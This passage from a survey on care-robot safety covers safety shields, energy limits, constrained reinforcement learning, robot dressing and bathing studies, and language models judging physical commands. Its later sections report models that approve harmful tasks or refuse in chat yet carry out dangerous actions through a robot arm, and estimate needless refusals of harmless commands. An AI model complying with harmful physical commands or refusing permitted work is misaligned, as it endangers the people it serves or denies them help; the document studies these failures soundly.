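The filter that Wu and colleagues built for feeding and kitchen work is part of E2-CARE, a larger system from Cornell University. People wrote its hard limits in advance, and a language model proposes its soft limits.

The system keeps a three-dimensional map of the room, the people in it and the robot, including any tool it is holding. Each rule specifies a part of the robot, a person or object, a measurement (distance, region, orientation or speed) and a threshold. Besides the 10 cm distance from people, the hard limits in the cutting example keep each joint within its range and the robot's links 5 cm apart.

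Hard and soft limits both become control barrier functions. The filter must satisfy the hard ones exactly, but it can violate a soft one for a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. The language model writes the soft rules once per skill, which takes about two seconds, while the filter and a simple person detector run continuously. A soft rule could therefore be out of date by the end of a long task, for example if a visitor has sat down since it was written.

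In Wu and colleagues' formula, the change in distance depends only on the robot's joint speeds, not on how fast the person moves. The filter therefore responds to someone leaning in only when the next measurement shows a smaller gap. In the face example, a person who kept leaning in could cross the 10 cm limit before the filter made the robot back away.

The researchers tested the system in 130 simulated homes, 30 of which had equipment such as hospital beds and hoists. They compared it with versions of itself that lacked the map or the constraints, and with two earlier methods. The earlier methods were Nominal CBF, which enforces a fixed set of rules, and SemanticSafe, which derives rules from an unstructured list of objects. The table gives the average share of time steps in which a Kinova Gen3 arm met every constraint.

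| Scenario | Perfect perception | E2-CARE | No map | No constraints | SemanticSafe | Nominal CBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, person watching television | 100.0% | 96.1% | 68.3% | 34.8% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| Feeding at a shared table | 95.2% | 90.0% | 54.3% | 35.8% | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| Cooking near the person | 100.0% | 92.0% | 77.0% | 45.8% | 72.0% | 69.2% |
| Cooking with a carer present | 89.1% | 82.8% | 67.1% | 30.7% | 59.4% | 45.8% |
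| Bathing in a bathtub chair | 83.1% | 75.2% | 56.3% | 33.6% | 55.8% | 54.6% |
| Bathing in bed | 73.5% | 65.9% | 45.2% | 41.6% | 42.5% | 43.7% |
| Combing hair, person watching television | 96.6% | 87.0% | 64.1% | 38.4% | 65.4% | 59.8% |
| Combing hair, person talking to a carer | 95.7% | 85.3% | 45.7% | 33.3% | 55.3% | 47.3% |

In every scenario, the full system did better than every alternative except the version with perfect perception. Without the map, the robot sometimes pointed a knife at someone or carried a wet sponge over an electrical device. SemanticSafe often generated so many rules that no movement could satisfy them all, and the robot stopped. Performance also depended on the robot's body, as two arms with a more limited range of movement met every constraint only about 55% of the time.

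The system's range in the paper's text, 82.8% to 96.1%, excludes both bathing scenarios. Bathing is the intimate care task on the list, and when bathing someone in bed, the robot broke at least one constraint about a third of the time. That figure counts hard and soft constraints together, so it doesn't show how often the robot came too close to the person. Even with perfect perception, the result for bathing in bed was 73.5%, so better cameras alone would not close the gap.

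The user study covered feeding at a shared table, which was tested with two different robot arms, and cooking together. For the cooking, the researchers trained a vision-language-action model on 300 demonstrations of cutting and peeling, so a learned policy moved the knife while the filter limited where the blade could go. When someone approached, the robot moved back and turned the blade away.

Five people aged 20 to 26 in each scenario rated perceived safety, appropriateness and satisfaction on a seven-point scale. At the table, they rated the full system significantly higher than the version without constraints. For safety reasons, the researchers did not test the unconstrained version with a knife, so the cooking ratings have no comparison. The study shows that a few young adults felt safe, but it isn't evidence about injury rates or how an older person would react.

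### Limiting energy instead of distance

A distance rule doesn't work for a task that involves touching. Another kind of shield allows contact but limits how hard the robot can hit someone. This kind has the best hardware results.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents SARA shield, which builds on earlier work by Thumm and Matthias Althoff at the Technical University of Munich. Before each small movement, the shield plans the movement and a full stop after it. It calculates everywhere the robot could be until it has stopped, and everywhere each part of the person's body could be by then if it moved at up to 1.6 m/s. If these areas don't overlap, the robot may proceed. If they do, the shield checks whether the robot's kinetic energy would be low enough for the body part it might hit. If the movement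 fails both checks, the robot carries out the last stop that passed. The robot therefore always has a checked way to stop, provided that it starts from rest.

The energy limits come from pain research. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety limits, the industrial specification ISO/TS 15066 treats flesh as a spring. In this model, the force at which pressure starts to hurt a part of the body determines how much energy that part can absorb, which in turn determines how fast the robot may move. The speeds below assume an effective mass of 4.26 kg at the point of contact, which Thumm and colleagues calculated for their robot arm in one test.

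| Contact | Energy limit | Corresponding speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, blunt surface | 1.6 J | 0.87 m/s |
| Hand, blunt surface | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Face, blunt surface | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Any part clamped against something by an edge | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |

The last row shows why the shield also checks whether a person could be clamped between the robot and a table or wall. A trapped arm can't swing away from a blow as a free arm can. In earlier experiments, injuring skin with a sharp shape took 5 to 20 times more speed in free contact than in clamped contact.

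On a real arm working beside a person, SARA shield let the robot cover 93.7% of the path it would have covered without a shield. An earlier version that avoided all contact allowed 55.9%. The researchers also pressed the arm against a device that measures force and imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They tried four tool shapes on five simulated body parts, five times each, and no reading exceeded the limit. In these tests they told the shield where the "person" was, so the tests did not measure errors in finding people.

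Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, combined an energy shield with a policy trained to be gentle. Their robot arm took small objects from people's hands, a task in which some contact is unavoidable. The shield scales down any command that would give the gripper more than 0.30 J. In 360 handovers with 12 people, the force stayed below 10 newtons, against a comfort limit of 50. It's hard to know how much the shield contributed, because in simulation the trained policy alone had a median peak force below 10 newtons.

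The shield's guarantee is also weaker than it appears. A hand that behaves like a spring can absorb 0.30 J while keeping the force below 50 newtons only if it gives way by at least 12 mm. A hand held in the air probably would, but one resting on a table might not.

Factories have started to use the same limits. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) compared a deployed robot with SARA's thresholds and found a peak energy of 0.295 J, below the 0.49 J limit for a hand.

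SARA shield's experiments located people with a motion-tracking system, which few patients would have at home. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, replace it with two cameras and a learned model that predicts where the person will move. The method measures the model's errors on data kept out of training and draws a sphere around each predicted joint, large enough to contain the true position with a chosen probability. The resulting regions are 7.6 times smaller than those that assume the fastest possible human movement, so the robot stops less often. A monitor detects unfamiliar input and substitutes earlier predictions for a short time.

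The estimated rate of dangerous failures was at most 0.95 per million hours, just inside the range for performance level d. The researchers call this necessary but not sufficient for that level. The figure assumes that the person spends 2.3 minutes of each hour within the robot's workspace, but someone being dressed is within reach the whole time. If the risk grew in proportion, the rate would be about 25 per million hours, which is only level a. The method also assumes that exactly one person is present, so it can't yet handle a carer walking in. It checks only that the robot avoids contact, so helping someone into a sleeve would require the energy limits again.

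Energy shields are also limited in care because kinetic energy measures the impact, not the push that follows. An arm moving at 1 cm/s has almost no kinetic energy, but its motors can still press hard on a neck or drag a sleeve against a bent elbow. Thumm and colleagues designed SARA shield for the first half-second of contact. They added a separate force sensor to stop the robot if it kept pressing, and for a dressing robot this sensor matters more than the shield.

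### Where the guarantee ends

The proofs behind all of these shields apply to a model of the world, which may be wrong or may leave the robot with no safe action.

The most common error will probably be misjudging where people are. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that E2-CARE's safety depends on its perception. If the camera places a face 4 cm too far away, the 10 cm rule keeps the hand only 6 cm from it. Designers can add errors of a known size to the limit, which would make it 14 cm here. SARA shield accounts for measurement error this way. But no extra margin helps if the system misses the person completely, perhaps because a blanket or the cardigan covers them.

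The model's assumptions about people can also be wrong. SARA shield assumes that nobody approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s or deliberately moves into a painful contact. Someone with dementia might push an arm away or hit it, and an involuntary spasm has the same effect. Its limits for sharp contact also assume that human skin resembles the skin of animal dewclaws (the small claws above the foot), which is questionable for the thin skin of an 85-year-old.

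Sometimes the rules conflict. Suppose a carer bends over the bed, 18 cm from the patient, with the gripper between them. Even a gripper with no width can't stay at least 10 cm from both people. Soft limits can be relaxed, but if both limits are hard, the filter has no solution. E2-CARE also limits how far the filter may depart from the policy's command, so a large enough mistake by the policy could require a correction that exceeds that limit.

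A shield needs a fallback for when no safe action is left. The shield that Pranger and Könighofer describe takes the action with the lowest risk, which is sensible but no longer keeps the risk below the threshold. SARA shield treats a complete stop as safe. That is usually right in a factory, but not when a sleeve is caught on an elbow or a person is in mid-lift. A care robot may need a different safe state for each stage of each task, such as a slack sleeve or a person sitting back on the bed. Engineers would then have to prove that the robot can always reach the safe state for its current stage.

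### When the robot has to touch the face

A fixed limit can prevent a robot from doing its task. A robot that must stay 10 cm from someone's face can't put food in their mouth, so the distance rule has to be off for part of every bite. Wu and colleagues switch to a different controller while transferring food. This controller yields when it meets resistance, and the robot makes an emergency stop if the force exceeds a set limit.

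If the learned policy decides when to switch, the rule is only as reliable as the policy it was supposed to restrain. E2-CARE switches at a step in a plan, which is more predictable, but the plan may reach that step just as the diner turns to speak to someone. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a filter that ignores one object, which a human operator selects as the target. The closest equivalent in feeding would be a button the diner presses before each bite. This gives the decision to the right person, but many people who need feeding can't press a button. An open mouth is the natural alternative signal, although people also open their mouths to talk, yawn or refuse.

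The exception should be as narrow as possible. It could apply only to the spoon and the mouth, so that the rest of the arm still keeps its distance and the spoon stays away from the eyes. During the transfer, an energy limit can replace the distance rule. For a blunt spoon, the face limit of 0.11 J would allow about 0.23 m/s with an arm like the one Thumm and colleagues tested. A fork needs more caution, particularly if the diner's head is against a headrest, because the contact could then be clamped. The limit for a clamped edge would lower the speed to about 0.10 m/s.

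The controller also has to keep the rule off until the spoon is clear of the diner's mouth. While the spoon is in the mouth, the distance is zero and h is −10 cm. If the rule from the face example came back on then, the filter would require the gap to widen at 0.20 m/s or faster, and the robot would pull the spoon out whether or not the diner had let go of it. The controller therefore also has to detect when the diner has finished the bite.

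## How can a policy be trained to keep within limits?

A shield corrects a policy's commands without changing the policy. Training can change the policy so that it seldom proposes a movement that needs correcting. In constrained reinforcement learning, actions can have a cost as well as a reward, and training has to keep the expected total cost within a set limit.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the standard definition. Among all policies whose expected cost is at most d, training looks for the one with the highest expected reward:

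maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R is its expected total reward and J_C is its expected total cost. For a dressing robot, the reward could be the length of arm covered. The cost could be 1 each time the pull exceeds a force limit, with a budget of 0.01 violations per dressing. Designers can add other costs, such as one for touching the neck, each with its own budget.

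### Penalties with a fixed weight

A simpler method is to subtract the cost, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the reward, as Hao and colleagues did with force. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement. The weight determines how much reward offsets a given cost, and nobody knows in advance which weight will meet the required limit. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's connections had to be removed. Finding a suitable weight took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can meet the requirement in one.

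Sometimes no weight works. Suppose training could produce three dressing policies, and the budget is one violation per 100 dressings:

| Policy | Arm covered | Violations per 100 dressings |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 60% | 0 |
| Moderate | 70% | 1 |
| Rough | 90% | 2 |

The moderate policy covers the most of the arm within the budget. If training subtracts w points of coverage for each violation, the moderate policy scores higher than the gentle one only when w is below 10, and higher than the rough one only when w is above 20. No w meets both conditions, so training with a fixed weight never selects the moderate policy. It selects the rough policy when w is below 15 and the gentle one when w is above 15.

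Ramirez and colleagues also object that a fixed weight makes a requirement easy to relax without anyone noticing, because lowering the weight looks like routine tuning. Raising a budget from 0.01 to 0.02, by contrast, is a visible decision that a nurse or regulator can dispute.

They accept penalties for mere preferences. Hao and colleagues' penalty is easier to defend by that standard, because a separate force cut-off served as the ban. Some penalties apply only once the cost exceeds the budget. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on a newer constrained method, these often need large weights that can make a policy overcautious.

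### Adjusting the weight during training

The Lagrange multiplier method is a penalty whose weight changes as training goes on. The policy learns to maximise

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where λ, the multiplier, is the current weight. After each round of practice, the training program compares the measured cost with the budget and updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η × (measured cost − d), but never below zero.

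The designer chooses η, which sets how quickly the weight responds. Suppose η is 100 and the robot breaks the force limit in 5 of 100 practice dressings. The weight rises by 100 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 4, so force matters more in the next round. If the robot then completes a round with no violations, the weight falls by 1, and getting the sleeve on matters relatively more.

The designer no longer has to guess the exchange rate, but the weight may not settle. With the three policies above, it could keep crossing 15, and training would alternate between gentle and rough policies. In a similar mathematical example, Ramirez and colleagues reached the right answer only after damping the updates. The weight also usually starts at zero, so the robot can break the limit without penalty in the first rounds. That is tolerable in simulation or behind a shield, but not when the robot is training on a person.

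Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced, is designed to keep the policy near the cost budget throughout training. Each update uses recent trials to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then makes the change with the highest predicted reward among those predicted to keep the cost within budget. It also limits how far the new policy may differ from the old one, because the predictions are reliable only for small changes.

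The method guarantees that the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits the size of the update and γ sets how much future costs count. ε is the largest average difference that the new policy's next action could make to the expected cost, starting from any one situation. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 × ε. Even if ε is only 0.001, the guarantee allows 1.4 violations per dressing on top of a budget of 0.01. The true excess is likely to be much smaller, but the proof doesn't rule out a large one.

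Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, compared five standard methods on a simulated task in which a robot drives to a goal past hazards, with a cost budget of 25 per attempt. Only constrained policy optimisation met the budget, with an average cost of 19, but it did so largely by not doing the task, and its reward was 2.9. Three of the other methods, including two that used a multiplier, had rewards of about 25 and average costs of 47 to 52.

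### Seven violations a year

Suppose a dressing policy meets its budget of 0.01 violations per dressing and dresses someone twice a day. It may still break the force limit 0.01 × 2 × 365 = 7.3 times a year. Across 10,000 robots, that is 73,000 violations a year.

The constraint also doesn't control how hard the robot pulls in those seven cases. If each violation adds 1 to the total, a pull one newton over the limit counts the same as one that breaks a bone. The constraint doesn't require consistent behavior either. A robot that tossed a coin before each dressing to choose between the gentle and rough policies would cover 75% of the arm on average, with one violation per 100 dressings. It would meet the budget and score better than the moderate policy.

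The average also doesn't show who gets hurt. If training covers 100 people equally, and the robot breaks the limit every time it dresses one woman, whose elbow doesn't straighten, but never with the other 99 people, the average is exactly 0.01. If it dresses her twice a day, she suffers 730 violations a year.

Setting the budget to zero turns the constraint into an absolute ban only on paper, because training estimates the violation rate from a limited number of trials, and a rare violation may not occur in any of them. A developer would need about 300 dressings without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.01, and no number of trials can show that it is zero.

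### Limiting the worst cases

A designer can instead limit the average cost of the worst dressings. Researchers call this average the conditional value at risk. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, a policy has no cost in 90 attempts out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its overall average is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but its average over the worst tenth is 100.

The same 0.01 budget is ten times stricter when it applies to the worst tenth of dressings. If violations are rare and happen one at a time, that tenth contains all of them, so its average is ten times the overall average. The robot could then break the limit about 0.7 times a year instead of seven. A designer could also apply the calculation to people instead of dressings. In the example of the 100 people, the worst-off ten would average 0.1 violations per dressing, which is ten times the budget, even though the overall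 average is within it.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) instead limits the probability that the total cost of a dressing attempt exceeds a chosen bound. This controls how often bad dressings happen but not how bad they are.

These limits are hard to meet. On three simulated navigation tasks, Tetteh and Fleming found that the worst tenth of attempts used 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget under standard methods. They then tried four stronger kinds of constraint in 38 training runs, but the robots' reward fell towards zero before the worst cases came within budget. Results were much better for simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit, where several methods kept even the worst attempts within budget while the robots still moved well.

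Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst cases can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce attempts that are both safe and successful. They also think the navigation tasks may be hard because the hazards lie where the robot needs to go. If so, dressing may be more like navigation than running, since the robot has to move each sleeve past the elbow, where it could hurt the person. This is only an analogy, because none of their robots touched anyone.

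### Dressing people

The 2023 dressing system that Zhanyi Sun and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University is a useful starting point, because they compared these training methods with a filter based on their learned force model. In simulation, with the person's arm still, they got these results:

| Method | Arm covered | Average force above the limit (simulation units) | Practice dressings in the test setting |
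|---|---|---|---|
| Vision only | 77% | 45.5 | 0 |
| Trained with a force penalty | 58% | 7.5 | 7,987 |
| Trained with a Lagrange multiplier | 52% | 4.8 | 8,278 |
| Vision with the force filter | 74% | 2.7 | 225 |

The multiplier reduced excess force more than the penalty did, but it also covered less of the arm. The filter did better than both on each measure and used only a small fraction of the practice. The amount of practice matters because a real dressing takes about a minute and needs a volunteer. The researchers considered the two trained policies impractical to test on people.

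The force model was trained on 264 dressings of 11 people, and the filter was then tested on ten other people, aged 19 to 36, who held their arms still during 240 trials. The filter's threshold was 5.4 newtons, and a separate cut-off ended the trial at 15 newtons. The robot covered 81% of the arm with the filter, compared with 71% without it. Force above the threshold averaged 0.09 newtons, compared with 0.34 and 0.39 for the two versions without the filter. Some pulls still exceeded the threshold, because the model made errors and because in 4% of steps it predicted that every movement under consideration would be too forceful.

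Hao and colleagues produced the strongest successor that uses force in training. They started with a vision policy trained in simulation and used it in 192 trials to dress eight people, aged 21 to 29, who moved their arms. They then retrained the policy on those recordings, with the force reading as an extra input and the force penalty in the reward. In 168 trials with 12 new people, the retrained policy covered 85% of the arm. But the penalty had a fixed weight, so training set no limit on how often the robot could pull too hard.

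In their simulations with moving arms, the force-trained policy beat the filter. The filter's advantage in 2023 may therefore have depended on people keeping still, as well as on how much practice the trained policies needed.

The most notable dressing study of 2026, *Dressing in Motion*, is by a different group, Haoxiang Sun and colleagues. They ran 252 trials with nine people. In the 36 trials that used the full system, it covered 88% of the arm on average, which isn't directly comparable with the 85% because the garments and movements were different. The policy worked well when people waved or moved their arms up and down, but it covered only half the arm when they reached out to take an object. The study is a step forward in testing adaptation to movement, but it adds little as a test of learned limits on force, since the policy doesn't measure force and the researchers judged comfort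 from participants' ratings.

### Forces in bathing

The simulated bathing benchmark by He and colleagues, from September 2026, measured force on each part of the body. The best of its three methods used a language model to choose among scripted movements. That method had a median peak force of 19.5 newtons and exceeded the benchmark's cautious force limits in 36 of 140 trials. When the researchers raised the limits to the full pain thresholds, one of the 102 completed trials failed the force check.

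VoxPoser, a method that uses language and vision models to plan a path, was far gentler, with a median peak force of 1.5 newtons. But it completed only 28% of trials. In most of its failures, it reached the person but didn't press or move enough to wash or push anything. This robot would score well on a force budget alone, so anyone testing a learned constraint also needs to report how much of the task the robot finished.

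The vision-language-action model in the benchmark touched the simulated person in only 30 trials, always on the wrong part of the body, with a median peak force of 15.4 newtons. None of the three methods was trained with constraints, so the benchmark shows how unconstrained robots fail but does not test whether a budget would help. Its simulated body also matches measurements from a care manikin, not from human tissue.

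### Constrained training for vision-language-action models

SafeVLA, from 2025, applied constrained training to these larger models. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), its developers define unsafe events, create scenes that provoke them, and train the model to maximise reward while keeping each type of unsafe event within its own limit. *VLSA* (2025) objects that such retraining takes a lot of computing power and still leaves safety open to trade-offs. These objections also serve the paper's case for using a filter instead, but the seven violations a year support the second one.

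Later work tries to fix the multiplier's weaknesses, which Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, say are that it often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. Despite its name, their method changes how the model learns. It trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. Training then rewards progress on the task when the robot can, and recovery when it is close to danger. On five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, this cut safety costs by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the task success rate by 0.13.

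*SafeDojo* (2026) trains the policy inside a world model, a network that predicts video of what would happen after each action. The cost signal is the predicted risk of a collision. In care, this could let the robot make its early mistakes in predicted video instead of on a patient.

There appears to be no published test in which a vision-language-action model trained under such constraints touched a person. The existing tests involve moving through rooms and handling objects, where designers can usually treat a collision as a failure. A washing robot has to touch the person, so its cost function must depend on where it touches and how hard. Cameras provide little of that information. Tayal and Nambi use a vision-language model to score how safe a scene looks, but a hand resting on a shoulder looks much like a hand pressing on it.

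### Noticing a caught elbow

A trained policy can respond to a snag before the force builds up, which a threshold can't. Suppose a sleeve catches on an elbow when the force is 4 newtons, and the force then rises by 4 newtons a second. A threshold of 18 newtons stops the robot after 3.5 seconds. A policy that recognises the snag after one second can slacken the cloth at 8 newtons.

Engineers could write a simple version of this by hand, such as a rule to stop if force rises while the sleeve stays still. But a bent elbow also raises the force, by an amount that depends on the garment and the arm's position. A learned policy can combine these clues. In Hao and colleagues' simulations, retraining only the force part of the network cut coverage of the upper arm from 64% to 49%. Retraining on vision alone did even worse.

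The 2023 trials with people offer more direct evidence. Zhanyi Sun and colleagues observed that the vision policy often got the garment caught, partly because simulated cloth is stretchier and more slippery than real cloth. Their force model steered the robot away from movements that would snag the garment, so limiting the force increased the amount of arm covered. The learned part was a prediction inside a filter, so a designer can get some of this benefit without leaving enforcement to the policy.

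Neither study measured how early the robot reacted to a snag. Hao and colleagues' robot took about one second per step, so it would have had little chance to react within the first second.

### Bodies missing from the data

A policy learns from its training data which movements cause high force, and it may respond badly to a body or movement unlike any in that data. Hao and colleagues saw this when some participants pulled the sleeve and the gripper down hard as they lowered their arms. They had collected their training data with wide or stretchy sleeves, which seldom produced such forces, and then tested the policy with narrow sleeves that didn't stretch. They suspect that this mismatch contributed to the failures. They had also asked the people in the training data to move more slowly than they naturally would, so the data probably included few movements as fast as a spasm.

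The 2023 force model's average error was 0.006 newtons for the volunteers it was trained on and 0.048 newtons for new ones, about eight times as much. The larger error is still tiny, but both groups were adults aged 50 or under who could hold an arm steady. Zhanyi Sun and colleagues expect the model to work for older people if it is trained on them, which is plausible, but hardly anyone has collected the necessary data.

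Training data is scarce mainly because collecting it is risky. To learn what causes high force, a model needs examples of high force, and in the 2023 study some of these came from having the robot make random movements while dressing people. Few ethics committees would approve that for an 85-year-old with fragile skin. Wu and colleagues add that most large robot datasets come from places with no people present, so they can't supply the missing data. One well-known dataset of about 130,000 demonstrations took 17 months to collect.

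Fatigue can also make it harder to collect training data from frail people. Most of Hao and colleagues' young volunteers had tired arms by the end of a 60- to 90-minute session. In the training study, eight people each contributed 24 trials. If frail people could manage only four each, the same 192 trials would need 48 people, each of whom might need transport, a carer and a longer rest. People with dementia are among those most likely to need help with dressing, but they may be unable to consent to research.

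Researchers often use healthy stand-ins instead. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), a robot cleaned ground coffee off eight people who had no visible mobility limitations but had practised simulating limited mobility. Seven preferred the new method to the alternative. A healthy person can keep still on request, but can't imitate a shoulder that hurts when it moves or skin that has lost feeling.

When disabled people do take part, researchers may leave out physical contact. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) recruited people with paralysis to say how fast a robot should move and how close it should come. The study excluded feeding and handing objects over, and a person controlled the arm remotely. These choices were reasonable for a study of preferences, but the study produced no data on touching participants.

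Simulation can fill part of the gap. Hao and colleagues varied the length and thickness of the simulated arm. Their policy had practised in that simulator only on a medium body, but it worked almost as well on the largest body as on the smallest. They didn't vary joint stiffness or reactions to pain, which could matter more than arm size for the woman whose elbow doesn't straighten. If nobody like her is in the data, the measured cost can be zero while the robot hurts her every morning.

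## Can a language model decide which physical commands to refuse?

Some harmful actions take hardly any force. A robot that moves a woman's walking stick across the room touches nobody, and a training penalty based on force would stay at zero. But if she can't walk without the stick, she is now stuck in her chair, and care law may treat that as restraint. The same movement would have helped her if she had asked the robot to put the stick aside while she ate.

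A force sensor can't distinguish these cases, because they differ in who asked, whose stick it is and what she needs it for. A fixed ban on moving walking sticks would block both. Researchers have therefore tried giving the decision to a language model, a network trained on text that can evaluate an instruction using a description of the scene. This model would decide whether the robot should act at all, whereas the language model in E2-CARE only proposes soft limits on how the robot moves.

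### The mobility-aid study

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, put a similar case to four chatbots. They used the versions available in December 2023: Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot running on GPT-4, ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, and HuggingChat on Llama 2. The prompt described a language model that controlled a robot with arms, received accurate descriptions of the robot's camera images, and could talk to people. Each chatbot filled in a table of tasks, marking each one acceptable or unacceptable and rating its difficulty, but no robot carried out the tasks.

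The researchers wrote 31 harmful tasks and mixed in ordinary ones such as making coffee. Copilot approved one of the harmful tasks, Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. The only harmful task all four chatbots approved was moving people's mobility aids into a corner.

The researchers ran each prompt only once, so these counts are rough. Nothing in the task indicated whether the owners had agreed, and a robot should move someone's wheelchair or stick only with permission, so the researchers count approval as a failure. But the table had no option for "ask first", which would have been the best answer. The result shows that none of the chatbots treated the missing permission as a reason to refuse, but not that they would take a stick from someone who was objecting.

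The wording of a task also affected the answers. ChatGPT and HuggingChat both rejected a task labelled "sexual predation", but both approved photographing a shower room every 15 minutes. This is a serious weakness for care, where people usually describe the action they want without naming the harm. A relative who wants to keep a woman in her chair is more likely to say "put her walking frame by the door" than "restrain her".

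The chatbots made fewer mistakes when asked directly whether a task was acceptable. When the table covered only difficulty, they misjudged about a fifth of all tasks, either allowing harmful ones or refusing harmless ones. With the acceptability column, they misjudged about an eighth.

Lindahl (2025) described the study for Carnegie Mellon University in November 2025, after the *International Journal of Social Robotics* had published it. The chatbots it tested were nearly two years old by then. The paper calls for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

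### What 2026 models do with a robot arm

No one appears to have published a repeat of the mobility-aid task with current models. Two tests from late 2026 come closest, because they compare a model's answers about a harmful command with its actions when it controls a robot.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google five harmful instructions. One was to stab a baby doll. The others sounded ordinary, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. They kept the tasks and objects the same and changed only whether the model responded in text or through a simulated two-armed robot. The table gives the results for both.

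| What the model had to do | Share of commands refused |
|---|---|
| Explain the steps to a user | 73% |
| Write a plan, having read that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Write a program that moves the robot | 25% |
| Move the grippers, using camera images | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects | 18% |
| Set the angle of each joint | 19% |

The models refused most often when they wrote a plan for a robot, so believing that they controlled one didn't by itself make them less careful. They refused less often when they had to issue the movements. Missing information can't explain the drop. In text, the models refused to put a power bank in water 68 times out of 70, but they never refused when they had the same list of objects and control of the grippers.

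Results were similar on a real robot, where models refused in 18% of 612 trials in which they moved the grippers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every request in text, refused none on the robot.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks in which the instruction sounded harmless but the scene made it dangerous. In one, a family member asks the robot to clear a knife off a cutting board, but the only free surface is a child's toy box. Attempts ended in the dangerous action 14% of the time in chat and 47% of the time with a simulated arm.

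Only the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, got clearly worse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. The two GPT models stayed at or below 10%, and Claude Fable 5.2 varied between 11% and 31% with no trend. A manufacturer that wants its care robot to work without an internet connection would probably choose an open-weight model.

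The two studies seem to disagree about closed models, even though both include GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Both teams used the evaluation package that *Inspect Robots* (2026) describes, so the software doesn't explain the difference. Part of it may be that Edward Sun and colleagues counted refusals, while Alt counted dangerous actions that the robot carried out. A dangerous action that the robot attempted but failed to complete would therefore count against the model only in Sun's study. The results may also differ because Alt's models chose from ready-made skills such as "pick" and "place", which left them less to work out. Neither explanation is certain, and a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on the more reassuring result.

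Current models are more likely than the 2023 chatbots to recognise a hazard and act anyway. In 73% of Alt's dangerous episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before going ahead. Better knowledge of hazards wouldn't prevent this failure, which is different from approving the removal of a mobility aid. Nearly all the hazards in both studies were physical, such as fire, blades and chemicals. Neither study tested whether a model notices that an object belongs to someone who hasn't agreed to lose it.

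### Google DeepMind's robot constitutions

One way to improve these judgements is to give the model written rules. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call a set of such rules a constitution. It is plain text that goes in front of every request. The team, from Google DeepMind, generated the rules in these steps:

1. They took random frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks in homes and offices.
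2. A vision-language model suggested something that would make the scene riskier, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator added it.
3. The vision-language model wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each, and rules that would prevent the bad ones.
4. A program merged the rules into a constitution, leaving out any that repeated or conflicted with those already in it.

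The researchers could then have a language model amend a rule. The model invents a situation in which following the rule would be wrong, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats this until it can find no more exceptions. For example, a ban on injuring humans would stop a robot surgeon from operating, so the amended rule tells the robot to minimise harm. Amendment tends to make rules more general, so the model applying them has more to interpret.

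The team built a benchmark called ASIMOV, in which a model is given a situation and an instruction and answers whether the instruction violates the constitution. The score is the percentage of answers that match human labels. The best generated constitution scored 84.3%, higher than the human-written constitutions and than using no constitution. Amending one generated constitution raised its score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

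A score of 84.3% means about one wrong answer in six. Suppose a robot has that accuracy on both harmful and harmless commands, and receives 100 commands a day, one of them harmful. It would accept the harmful command about one day in six and refuse about 16 of the 99 harmless ones every day. The real figures would probably be better, because most household requests are easier than benchmark questions and models have improved since early 2025. But when nearly all commands are harmless, a model that is usually right can still refuse far more often than it should.

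The benchmark contains about 2.9 million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140 items. Sermanet and colleagues break the totals down by source but give no count of items about care or disability. Such items may be rare among the pictures, which come from homes and offices, because people seldom film someone being washed there.

Another part of the benchmark starts from injuries treated in American emergency departments, 338,265 of them in 2023. This source includes older people only if they were injured. If someone moves a woman's walking stick out of her reach, she doesn't go to hospital unless she falls trying to get it. A benchmark built on injury reports will therefore contain many warnings about falls and few about being left in a chair.

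One of the generated constitutions does require the robot to obtain consent before performing any action, and a model that applied this rule would ask her about the stick. But the rule doesn't specify how the robot should establish consent, or whose consent counts when her daughter gives the order.

The researchers also sketch a separate "safety brain" that would check instructions before they reached the robot's body. It would block a command because of its effect on someone's life, even if the movement was gentle. They haven't built it, and they say their constitutions are for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees.

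### A principle learned from ethicists

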